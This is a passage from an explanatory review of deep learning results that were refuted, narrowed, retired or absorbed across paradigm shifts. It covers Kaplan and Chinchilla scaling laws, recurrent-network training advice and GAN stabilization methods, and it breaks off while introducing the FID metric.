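# Deep Learning Findings That Did Not Survive Earlier Paradigm Shifts, and What They Suggest for Alignment Research

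## What does it mean for a machine learning finding not to survive?

In deep learning, a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. Most of today's AI systems use it. Since 2012 the field has several times changed the kind of network it uses, the task it trains them on, or the training data, and each time researchers stopped using some accepted results. Some of those results were false, while others are still true but describe networks that few people build any more.

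A finding may not survive because it was wrong from the start, as was a 2020 recommendation about how to train language models. A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text, and its developers must divide a fixed amount of computation ("compute") between making the network larger and showing it more text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the network. With ten times the compute, they advised making it 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion adjustable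 numbers and 1.4 trillion tokens (word pieces) of training text, while Gopher had 280 billion adjustable numbers and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tasks.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was for some years the standard network for text. It reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, and at each step a component called the forget gate multiplies that memory by a number between 0 and 1. *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) evaluated some 10,000 alternative designs and found that adding 1 to the forget gate's input at the start of training closed the gap between the LSTM and its main rival. Without that change, the gate starts near 0.5, so the training signal halves with every step back in time and falls to about a millionth of its size after 20 steps. The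 advice still holds for anyone training an LSTM, but it doesn't apply to the transformer, which replaced the LSTM in most language systems and has no forget gate.

### How a network learns

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by four components: architecture, data, task and learning rule.

The architecture is the plan of the network. Simple units called neurons sit in layers, each layer passes numbers to the next, and every connection has a strength, its weight. (Weights make up nearly all of a network's adjustable numbers, or parameters.) Depth is the number of layers and width the number of neurons in a layer. The task takes the form of a loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on the data. The learning rule is some version of gradient descent:

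θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights together, L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training starts from random weights and takes many thousands of small steps, each in the direction opposite the gradient at that point. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps.

A network overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples along with the general pattern. Its loss on those examples can then be very low while it still does badly on new ones. The image classifier AlexNet, which won a well-known contest in 2012, had 60 million parameters but only 1.2 million training images. Its designers had to add shifted and mirrored copies of the images to the dataset to limit overfitting.

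Many systems train in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns something general from a large dataset, and fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller one for a particular purpose. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs needs fewer pictures to learn to recognize foxes than an untrained one.

Attention lets a network draw directly on the parts of the input that matter most for each output. A translation network, for example, can use the one or two source words that correspond to the next word of its translation. The transformer, an architecture built around attention, processes all positions of a text in parallel during training instead of step by step, which makes it fast to train on modern chips.

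A scaling law, finally, is a formula for how loss falls as a system grows. Hoffmann and colleagues used this one:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training. Compute C is roughly 6ND, so for a given C a larger N means a smaller D. Minimizing L under that constraint gives a best N that grows as C to the power β/(α+β). The fitted value of this exponent was 0.46, and two other estimation methods gave 0.50 and 0.49, compared with Kaplan's 0.73.

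The reasons for the disagreement took longer to settle. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to the learning rate, which normally shrinks over a training run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run and taken losses from partway through, which made short training look less effective than it is. Many of their models were also very small. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the disagreement mainly to the small models and to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They had left out the ones that turn tokens into numbers, which are a large share of a small model. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports over 900 training runs that first reproduced Kaplan's law and then, through successive corrections, reached Hoffmann's. The corrections included a shorter warmup (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises)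 for small models and separate tuning for each model size. Other teams have replicated the equal-growth result, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), though one of them found that the best ratio of text to model size depends on the text's quality.

### Four kinds of finding

Kaplan's paper also claimed that loss falls predictably, as a power law, as models grow, and that claim survived. Hoffmann and colleagues built on it. The numbers changed, partly because Kaplan's formula relating loss to compute had no term like E, but the pattern held. So we have to ask whether each claim survived, rather than whether the whole paper did, and claims come in different kinds.

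An observed *regularity* is a pattern that recurs in experiments, such as this power law. A training *recipe* is an instruction, like the one about the forget gate. An *explanation* gives a cause. In the family of recurrent networks, which includes the LSTM, plain versions have trouble connecting distant parts of a sequence. The accepted explanation is the vanishing gradient, in which the training signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps it travels. A *theoretical prediction* follows from the mathematics of an idealized network. For example, under one way of scaling an infinitely wide network, theory predicts that its features, the internal patterns it computes from its input, do not change during training.

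Different kinds of findings fail in different ways. A recipe can still work even if its inventors were wrong about why it works. A theoretical prediction can be a correct theorem but not apply to any network that people use.

### Four fates

A finding is *refuted* when someone shows it to be false in the setting where it was first claimed. Kaplan's advice is one example. An older one is the belief, common after the 1980s, that training a deep network from random initial weights was too difficult. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who built AlexNet, call that conclusion incorrect in the later prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Deep networks needed far more labeled data and computation than anyone had at the time. Calling this belief refuted is debatable, because the pessimists were right in practice, given the machines of the 1980s.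 But their conclusion was about the method itself, and it was wrong.

A finding is *narrowed* when it is still true, but only under conditions that have become rare. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) notes that support vector machines, a leading method before 2012, can often beat neural networks when data is scarce. This stayed true when the field moved to datasets of millions of examples, but it applied less often. The prediction that features stay frozen during training was also narrowed. Simon and colleagues accept the mathematics but add that most tasks require features that change.

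A *retired* recipe still works, but current systems do not need it. AlexNet was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor (GPU), so it kept half its neurons on each of two GPUs, which communicated only at certain layers. Its error rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than that of a single-GPU network with convolutional layers half as wide. Large models are now routinely spread over many chips, but they do not need AlexNet's particular wiring.

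The last fate, which is a kind of success, is to be *absorbed*. An absorbed finding becomes part of the next paradigm's practice, often under another name. *Deep Learning ideas that have stood the test of time*, a retrospective from 2020, describes one example. The gates of the LSTM inspired "highway" networks, and a simplified form of the highway connections became the shortcuts of the residual network (2015). These shortcuts let the training signal skip layers and made networks of over a hundred layers trainable. Similarly, attention began as an addition to recurrent translation systems and remained in use after those systems were replaced.

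Telling a refuted finding from a narrowed one requires a matched comparison, in which rival methods get the same compute, data and tuning effort. Such comparisons are scarce during a shift because the new method tends to come with more of all three. Dotan and Milli argue that a shift also changes the standard of comparison. In their account, the success of deep learning led researchers to evaluate methods mainly where data and compute were plentiful, which is where deep learning does best. If they are right, findings that "stopped mattering" did so partly because of what the field chose to measure.

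The effect also appears in researchers' careers. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed more than 5,000 researchers active at leading machine learning venues in the decade before the 2012 shift. After the shift, those who stayed closer to their earlier topics tended to publish more papers but have less citation impact, and previously successful researchers were slower to change topics. These results are correlational, and citations measure attention more than truth, but the results are consistent with the idea that expertise can lose its value without having been wrong.

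### The shifts since 2012

A paradigm shift here means a change in the architecture, training objective or data source that most leading systems use. There have been five since 2012, and they overlap.

- 2012, from hand-built features to deep convolutional networks. Until then, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recounts, programs described images with mostly mechanical calculations that people had designed, and learning came in only at the last step. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) records the change. Systems of the old type won the contest in 2010 and 2011, the second time with an error rate of 25.8%. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image), reached 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The more famous figure of 15.3% relied on extra training images. A year later the vast majority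 of entries were convolutional.
- About 2014 to 2017, LSTMs for language. In translation, one LSTM read the sentence and another wrote it out in the new language. Attention joined them in 2014.
- 2017 onward, transformers, first for language and then for images and speech. Most state-of-the-art general-purpose models are now transformers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts.
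- 2018 onward, pretraining without hand-made labels. In self-supervised pretraining the data supplies its own answers: BERT (2018) learned by filling in words that its designers had hidden, and GPT-3 (2020) by predicting the next word. Language-supervised pretraining brought something similar to images, most prominently with OpenAI's CLIP (2021), which learned from pictures paired with text from the web.
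- About 2022 onward, reinforcement learning on language models. After pretraining, developers reward a model for good outputs and penalize it for bad ones. At first the rewards came mainly from human preferences. More recently many come from automatic checks, for instance on mathematics and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from this later stage of training and from extra compute at the time of use.

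The phrase "paradigm shift" comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who used it for sciences that replace one theoretical framework with another. It fits machine learning only loosely because, as Dotan and Milli observe, types of model are not theories. *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) applies Kuhn's term to the transformer as a new organizing model within deep learning, not a complete break with it. This caution is justified, because one of the four components that Simon and colleagues list has barely changed. AlexNet's designers trained it by gradient descent, and developers train today's largest models by refined versions of the same rule.

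### Why alignment researchers care

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, mostly experiment on today's networks, but they worry most about later, more capable systems. Their work helps with those systems only if its results still hold for them. For example, interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside trained networks, often assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal vector space. Simon and colleagues list this among several assumptions whose limits nobody has yet worked out. If the assumption is false for today's networks, a safety method that relies on it may already be unreliable, and careful tests now could expose that. If it is true of transformers but not of whatever follows them, the method could fail on the new systems even though every original experiment still replicates.

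## What became of the training advice for recurrent networks?

Before the transformer, most people who trained networks on text or speech used recurrent networks and relied on specialized advice for training them. Much of that advice dealt with a single difficulty that follows from how recurrent networks compute.

What a plain recurrent network carries from step to step is a list of numbers called its state, which changes by this rule:

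hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the new state, and W, U and b hold the numbers that training adjusts. The function tanh maps each value to a number between −1 and 1. The network uses the same W at every step.

Suppose the first word of a text matters for a prediction 100 words later. To learn this, gradient descent needs to know how a small change in the early state would have changed the late one. The chain rule of calculus gives the answer as a product, with one factor for each of the T steps in between:

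∂h_T/∂h₀ = J_T × J_(T−1) × … × J₁

Each factor Jₜ is the matrix W with its rows scaled by the slope of tanh at that step. With a single neuron and no tanh, every factor is the same number w, and the product is w to the power T. If w is 0.9, the product over 100 steps is about 0.00003, so the early word has almost no influence on training. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. If w is 1.1, the product is about 13,800, and one update can change the weights far too much, which is called the exploding gradient problem.

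In a larger network, the eigenvalues of W take the place of w. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a vector along one of its special directions. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) shows that, without the tanh, the signal vanishes over long distances if the largest eigenvalue is below 1 in size, and can explode only if it is above 1. The tanh makes vanishing more likely because its slope never exceeds 1.

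Exploding gradients are easier to handle than vanishing ones. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) point out that a huge gradient is easy to detect and shrink. A tiny gradient could mean either that the network has failed to learn a connection between two distant words or that no connection exists.

### How the LSTM works

The LSTM adds a separate memory, cₜ, and three gates that control it:

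fₜ = σ(W_f hₜ₋₁ + U_f xₜ + b_f) (forget gate)

iₜ = σ(W_i hₜ₋₁ + U_i xₜ + b_i) (input gate)

oₜ = σ(W_o hₜ₋₁ + U_o xₜ + b_o) (output gate)

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ tanh(W_c hₜ₋₁ + U_c xₜ + b_c)

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The input gate sets how much new information enters the memory, the forget gate sets how much of the old memory stays, and the output gate sets how much of the memory the rest of the network can use. Along the direct path through the memory, the training signal is multiplied at each step by fₜ, the forget gate's value. The network can therefore learn to keep the forget gate near 1 when it needs to retain information.

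The original 1997 LSTM had no forget gate and carried its memory over from step to step. According to van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Forget Gate*, Gers and colleagues added the gate in 2000 because the memory could otherwise grow without limit and eventually break the network.

### The advice of the period

**Gradient clipping** shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold to that threshold and keeps its direction. Pascanu and colleagues argued that exploding gradients come from steep walls in the loss surface, where an ordinary step would throw the weights far away. In their experiments, clipping lowered the loss on both training and test data, so it helped optimization and did not only limit overfitting. It did not fix vanishing gradients. On an artificial task that required remembering the order of two symbols, clipping alone failed on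 sequences longer than 20 steps. With an added penalty that kept the signal from shrinking, the network solved the task every time on sequences of up to 200 steps.

The forget-gate bias of one that Jozefowicz and colleagues tested starts the gate at only about 0.73, and van der Westhuizen and Lasenby calculate that about 4% of the memory is left after ten steps. In *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, Tallec and Ollivier (2018) proposed chrono initialization, which chooses the biases to match the time range that the data is likely to require. For a sequence of 784 steps, the longest-lasting gates then start at about 0.9987 and keep 97% of their memory after 20 steps.

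**Identity or orthogonal initialization.** The identity matrix copies the state unchanged, and an orthogonal matrix rotates it without changing its length. Starting from either one keeps the signal from shrinking or growing, at least until training changes the weights. Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015), in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, started plain recurrent networks from the identity and replaced tanh with a function that sets negative values to zero. When given images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time, over 784 steps, their network misclassified 3% of the images, compared with 34% for an LSTM.

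**Truncated backpropagation.** Computing a gradient through a whole book requires storing every intermediate state, so practitioners cut the calculation off after a few dozen steps. The state still carried over from one stretch of text to the next, so the network could use older information, but the gradient didn't reach back to the steps that had stored it.

**Peephole connections** were added to LSTMs to let the gates read the memory directly. Their inventors wanted LSTMs to learn precise timings, which was hard because the gates had no access to the memory while the output gate was closed.

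**Recurrent dropout.** Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training to limit overfitting. Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, applied it to the connections between layers. On Penn Treebank, a small, standard text dataset, their best LSTM without dropout had a perplexity of 114.5, and a much larger one with dropout reached 78.4. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Later versions also dropped parts of the recurrent state, often the same parts at every step of a sequence.

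### Testing the parts

By 2015 the LSTM had collected many modifications, and few people had checked which were necessary. In *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2016) compared the standard design with eight variants, each with one part removed or changed, on classifying speech sounds, transcribing handwriting and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. For each combination of design and task, they tried 200 random choices of settings such as learning rate and network size, for a total of 5,400 runs and about 15 years of processor time.

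No variant was significantly better than the standard LSTM. Removing either the forget gate or the tanh applied to the memory before output hurt performance on all three tasks. The input and output gates mattered for speech and handwriting but not for music. Neither removing peepholes nor setting the input gate to one minus the forget gate made a significant difference on any task. The learning rate accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in results within each task, so a careless choice of learning rate could easily have hidden the effect of any architectural change.

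The networks in that study were small, with at most 200 memory blocks per layer. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) took up a similar question for language models with tens of millions of parameters. Researchers had recently reported better results from two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and a cell found by automated search (NAS). Melis and colleagues gave each design the same parameter budget and let an automatic tuner choose its settings, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

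With 24 million parameters on Penn Treebank, the LSTM reached a perplexity of 58.3, the searched cell 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. The gap was larger on Wikitext-2, where the LSTM scored 65.9 and the others 69.8 and 75.6. The 2014 LSTM that had scored 78.4 on Penn Treebank was the same size, so three years of better regularization and tuning had lowered perplexity by about 20 points without a new kind of cell. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favored LSTMs, and the designs were nearly level on a third dataset. But the comparison was matched, and it refuted the claim that the newer cells were better on the benchmarks where their inventors had reported an advantage.

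It also casts doubt on some comparisons that the LSTM lost. Le and colleagues had warned that better tuning might help their LSTM on the pixel task, where they measured an error rate of 34%. Three years later, van der Westhuizen and Lasenby reported an error rate of 1.5% for a standard LSTM on the same task.

### What attention changed

In a recurrent network, information from the first word reaches the thousandth only by passing through every step between them. Attention connects the two positions directly. The training signal between them still passes through the network's layers, but the number of factors in the product now depends on the network's depth rather than the length of the text. However, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues note in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) that the computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length.

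As a result, much of the old advice no longer applied. A transformer has no recurrent matrix to initialize to the identity and no recurrent state to apply dropout to. It also has no backpropagation through time to truncate, although its training signal still stops at the edge of the text it processes at once.

Some of this advice was already losing support while LSTMs were standard. Peepholes were falling out of use, and the "standard LSTM" that van der Westhuizen and Lasenby used as their baseline in 2018 did not have them. The argument that peepholes help with precise timing was not quite refuted, since none of Greff's three tasks was designed to test it. Identity initialization did not suit every task. In speech recognition, where only recent sounds matter, Le and colleagues found that starting from the full identity matrix slowed learning and sometimes made training diverge, so they multiplied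 the matrix by 0.01. In *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies*, Vorontsov, Trabelsi and colleagues (2017) found that forcing the matrix to stay orthogonal throughout training could slow learning and worsen the results.

Recurrent dropout was more clearly useful. When Melis and colleagues removed the version that drops the same parts at every step, the perplexity of their larger LSTM rose from 58.3 to 64.5. But they trained on small datasets, where overfitting was severe.

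The forget-gate advice now applies only to LSTMs and similar networks, where researchers still study it. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes chrono initialization as a popular scheme and analyzes how it interacts with the other gates. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) also examines how gate biases relate to the time scale of a network's memory. Newer recurrent designs such as Mamba and Hawk share the underlying idea of starting with memories that last about as long as the data requires, and their starting values resemble the chrono scheme.

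Developers of large transformers still routinely clip gradients by capping their length, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3. The original explanation for clipping fits transformers poorly, because a transformer does not multiply its signal by the same matrix at every position in the text. But gradients can become too large for other reasons, and the remedy does not depend on the cause. The details matter, however, as Greff and colleagues found when limiting every gradient value to between −1 and 1 hurt their speech results. They suspected that they had set the range too tight. People who still train traditional recurrent networks also use clipping, and the software library *FlashRNN* (2024) can limit the recurrent part of the gradient after every time step.

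### A later test of the old beliefs

Recurrent layers have since returned, partly in hybrid models that combine them with attention. One family, the deep state-space models, did very well on the Long Range Arena, a set of long-sequence tasks on which transformers mostly did poorly. The best known of these models, S4, takes its equations from control engineering and starts training from carefully derived values. Many researchers credited its success to those values. Orvieto and colleagues tested this by changing a plain recurrent network one step at a time until it performed about as well as S4.

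They first removed the tanh from the recurrence, which left hₜ = W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ. Researchers had regarded this nonlinearity as key to recurrent networks' power, but accuracy went up without it. The table gives test accuracy in percent at each stage. In sCIFAR the network classifies photographs from a sequence of pixels, in ListOps it evaluates nested arithmetic expressions, and in PathFinder it judges whether a line connects two points in an image.

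| Recurrent layer | sCIFAR | ListOps | PathFinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tanh | 69.9 | 43.9 | chance |
| Linear | 72.2 | 50.4 | chance |
| Linear and diagonal | 86.5 | 58.8 | chance |
| + exponential parameterization | 85.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| + eigenvalue size held below 1 | 87.2 | 59.4 | 93.5 |
| + tuned starting eigenvalues | 88.1 | 59.4 | 94.4 |
| + normalization | 89.0 | 60.2 | 95.1 |

The later steps all concern eigenvalues. In a linear recurrence, an input from j steps ago reaches the current state multiplied by W to the power j. A change of coordinates makes W diagonal, which splits the state into separate components, and each step multiplies a component by its own eigenvalue λ. A component with λ = 0.9 retains almost none of an input after 100 steps, while one with λ = 0.999 retains over a third after 1,000. The diagonal form also needs much less computation, and on sCIFAR it trained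 about eight times faster than an ordinary recurrent network.

Long memory therefore needs eigenvalues close to 1, but an update that pushes one past 1 makes the state explode. The solution was to change the parameterization, that is, which numbers the training adjusts. Orvieto and colleagues wrote each eigenvalue as

λ = exp(−exp(ν) + iθ)

and trained ν and θ. (Eigenvalues can be complex numbers, so i is the square root of −1 and θ sets how fast the component oscillates.) Whatever value ν takes, the size of λ stays below 1. PathFinder accuracy rose from 65.4% to 93.5% when they added this guarantee.

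A component that forgets slowly also accumulates more input. For random inputs, its average squared size is proportional to 1/(1−|λ|²), which is about 50 when |λ| is 0.99. To compensate, the final network, called the Linear Recurrent Unit, starts training with a normalization that scales each component's input down by √(1−|λ|²). On PathX, a version of the path task with 16,000 steps, the network reached 94.2%, but only with this normalization and with starting values of θ near zero.

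These results narrow the belief that the recurrence must be nonlinear. A single recurrent layer with tanh can in principle carry out any computation, while a single linear one cannot, but the nonlinear layers between Orvieto's recurrent layers provided enough nonlinearity. The special derivation behind S4's starting values also proved unnecessary, because random eigenvalues with suitable sizes and angles worked about as well. The account of vanishing and exploding gradients held up better, and Orvieto's team, which included Pascanu, used it to decide what to fix.

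### Not only vanishing gradients

That account was incomplete. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, identified another difficulty that appears even when gradients neither vanish nor explode over time. Because the network reuses the same weights at every step, changing a weight changes every update to the hidden state, and these effects accumulate when the network has a long memory. They call this the curse of memory.

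It already appears with one neuron, hₜ₊₁ = λhₜ + xₜ₊₁. For independent random inputs of variance 1, the average squared sensitivity of the state to λ is

(1 + λ²) / (1 − λ²)³

At λ = 0.9 this is about 264, and at λ = 0.99 it is about 250,000. The state remains stable in both cases, and its average squared size grows only from about 5 to 50. But the loss surface becomes so sharp that a step of ordinary size can overshoot badly.

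This gives another reason why some designs train well. In a diagonal network, each sensitive direction involves only a few parameters, so optimizers that adjust the step size for each parameter separately can compensate. When every neuron connects to every other, the sensitivity spreads across all the weights, and these optimizers have to take smaller steps for all of them. Zucchet and Orvieto trained both kinds of network to imitate another network with long memory. The Linear Recurrent Unit did much better with a tenth of the parameters, and most of the gain came from its nearly diagonal structure. LSTMs partly share this advantage because their gates act on each memory entry separately. Orthogonal matrices lack it, so a network that uses one can avoid vanishing gradients and still be hard to train. The mathematical analysis covers only linear diagonal networks, but measurements on gated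 networks at the start of training agreed with it.

Glorot initialization, a more basic piece of advice for networks of all kinds, draws the starting weights at random with a variance that keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. For a recurrent matrix of width n, the variance is 1/n. As n goes to infinity, the largest eigenvalue approaches 1, which suggests stability. Bar, Seleznova and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences*, point out that it approaches 1 from above, typically exceeding it by an amount on the order of 1/√n at realistic widths. A recurrent network compounds this excess at every step, so it matters once sequences are on the order of √n steps long. For a complex-valued matrix of width 500, their formula implies that the average squared size of the trace left by an input grows more than a hundredfold in 100 steps.

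They propose shrinking the starting weights slightly, so that the largest eigenvalue falls below 1 about 86% of the time. In their experiments, linear networks with the standard initialization failed to train on all three tasks. With the correction, they reached 81.5% on a pixel-by-pixel photograph task, 87.6% on judging film reviews and 47.5% on ListOps. Yet Orvieto and colleagues had trained linear networks from standard Glorot weights, reaching 72.2% on photographs and 50.4% on ListOps. Their photograph sequences were only a third as long, which may explain why training succeeded on that task. Sequence length cannot explain the ListOps result, so other details of the setup must also affect whether the instability prevents training.

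## Were the tricks for stabilizing generative adversarial networks ever necessary?

Image generation built up its own stock of training advice in the same years. One of the dominant methods was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator receives either a real image or one of the generator's and outputs D, the probability that the image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following quantity and the generator to lower it:

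V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images x and the second is over random z. In theory, the game has one equilibrium, in which generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator can do no better than output 1/2 for every image.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues recommended changing the generator's half of this loss when they introduced GANs in 2014. Suppose the discriminator computes a score s and applies the sigmoid, so that D = σ(s). The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D. This is close to zero when the discriminator confidently rejects an image, so the generator gets almost no training signal when its images are worst. If the generator instead raises log D(G(z)), the slope is 1 − D, which is close to 1 for the same images. This version, the non-saturating loss, became the usual baseline.

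GANs remained hard to train and failed in two main ways. The first was non-convergence, in which each network's updates kept undoing the other's progress. The second was mode collapse, in which the generator produced only a few of the kinds of image (modes) in the data. According to Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse was rare but partial collapse was common. For instance, a generator might produce many pictures of the same dog. Sometimes the generator moved from one mode to the next as the discriminator learned to reject each one.

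### A GAN with two parameters

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced non-convergence to an example small enough to solve by hand, the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sits at the point 0. The generator has one parameter, θ, and always outputs the point θ. The discriminator also has one parameter, ψ, and gives a point x the score ψx. The generator lowers, and the discriminator raises,

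L = f(ψθ) + f(0), where f(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0. With very small steps, the two parameters change at these rates:

dθ/dt = −ψ f′(ψθ)

dψ/dt = θ f′(ψθ)

Multiplying the first equation by θ and the second by ψ and adding them gives zero, so θ² + ψ² stays constant and the two parameters circle the equilibrium forever. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium are ±i/2, and because their real part is zero, a small disturbance rotates without shrinking. With a finite step size h and simultaneous updates, the distance from the equilibrium grows at every step, by a factor of √(1 + h²/4) near the center.

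The circling happens because nothing flattens the discriminator once the generator is right. When θ reaches 0, the discriminator's slope ψ is at its steepest and pushes the generator out the other side. Mescheder and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty of (γ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective. This adds −γψ to the second equation and changes the eigenvalues to

λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4)

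For any positive γ, both eigenvalues have negative real parts, so training spirals inward. At γ = 1, both equal −1/2 and the rotation disappears.

For full-sized networks the corresponding penalty is

R₁ = (γ/2) E[‖∇D(x)‖²]

where D now means the score before the sigmoid and the average runs over real images. R₂ is the same penalty on generated images. Mescheder and colleagues proved that either one makes training converge if the learning rate is small, the generator is capable of matching the data, and training starts close enough to the equilibrium.

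The example matters because natural images probably lie on a thin surface within the space of possible inputs, since almost every random grid of pixels looks like static. Earlier proofs that GANs converge near the equilibrium without a penalty assumed that the data spreads out through that space. The ordinary loss does not flatten the discriminator in directions that lead off the surface. With the non-saturating loss, however, the idealized Dirac-GAN does converge without a penalty, although extremely slowly. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, GANs without the penalty soon suffered mode collapse, while the R₁ penalty kept training stable.

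### The tricks and the reasons for them

Most of the well-known tricks are older than this analysis, and their inventors justified them by intuition or by a different theory. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* warned that many of the tricks seemed to help in some contexts and hurt in others.

Minibatch discrimination was a remedy for mode collapse. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, pointed out that a discriminator that judges each image separately cannot detect that the generator's images are all alike. They gave the discriminator an extra input measuring how close each image was to the others in its small batch. StyleGAN, the leading family of image GANs from 2018 onward, used a simpler version based on the standard deviation across the batch.

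Salimans and colleagues also used label smoothing, which trains the discriminator to output 0.9 instead of 1 for real images. This limits the discriminator's confidence, since an overconfident one can give the generator a poor training signal. They smoothed only the real labels because, if the target for fake images were also above zero, the ideal discriminator would score generated images above zero even when they were far from any real data, and training would push the generator away from them less strongly. The overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) reports an objection that even one-sided smoothing biases the ideal discriminator. The critics preferred instance noise, which adds random noise to both real and generated images to make them harder to tell apart. Instance noise leads to convergence on the Dirac-GAN.

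The Wasserstein loss came from a more theoretical argument. With an ideal discriminator, the original game minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) considered real and generated data lying on two parallel line segments a distance θ apart. The divergence is log 2 at every distance except zero, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the generated line. The Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to carry one distribution onto the other, is |θ|, which shrinks as the lines approach. To estimate this distance, the discriminator (now called a critic) gives each image an unrestricted score and is trained to widen the gap between its average scores for real and generated images. The estimate is valid only if the critic's slope never exceeds 1, or some other fixed limit.

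Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the limit by clipping every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, and they themselves called this "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, showed why. Clipping pushed the weights toward the two ends of the allowed range and produced critics that were far too simple. In a 12-layer critic the gradients vanished or exploded, depending on the clipping threshold. They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty,

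λ E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

where x̂ is a random point on a line between a real image and a generated one. To test it, they drew 200 random architectures and trained each with both this loss and the original one. By a moderate standard of image quality, 147 architectures succeeded only with the new loss, 42 with both and none only with the original. However, they had chosen the range of architectures to show where their method worked well.

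Spectral normalization (2018) also limits the critic's slope, by dividing each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018) notes in *The relativistic discriminator* that the method also helped GANs trained with other losses, so the benefit did not depend on the Wasserstein theory.

The last trick was to give the two networks separate learning rates. If the discriminator learns faster, it can stay close to the best response to the current generator, and Martin Heusel and colleagues proved in 2017 that training then converges under certain assumptions. One assumption is that the best discriminator changes smoothly as the generator changes. The Dirac-GAN violates this because the discriminator's best slope abruptly switches sign as θ crosses zero. Mescheder and colleagues found that separate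 learning rates did not help there.

Mescheder and colleagues also found that neither version of the Wasserstein GAN converges on the Dirac-GAN when the critic takes a fixed number of steps for each generator step. The gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues pulls the critic's slope toward 1, but the slope must be 0 for the generator to stay at the right answer. Arjovsky and colleagues had claimed that mode collapse is impossible when the critic is fully trained, but in practice they gave it five steps per generator step, so the claim did not cover the usual way of training. The gradient penalty still worked well in many real systems, and Mescheder and colleagues left open the question of why.

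### A comparison with equal tuning

To compare image generators, researchers needed a score. The most common one is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in the same paper as separate learning rates. It feeds real and generated images to Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and records the activations of one layer. It then summarizes each set of activations by its mean μ and covariance Σ and measures the distance between the two summaries:

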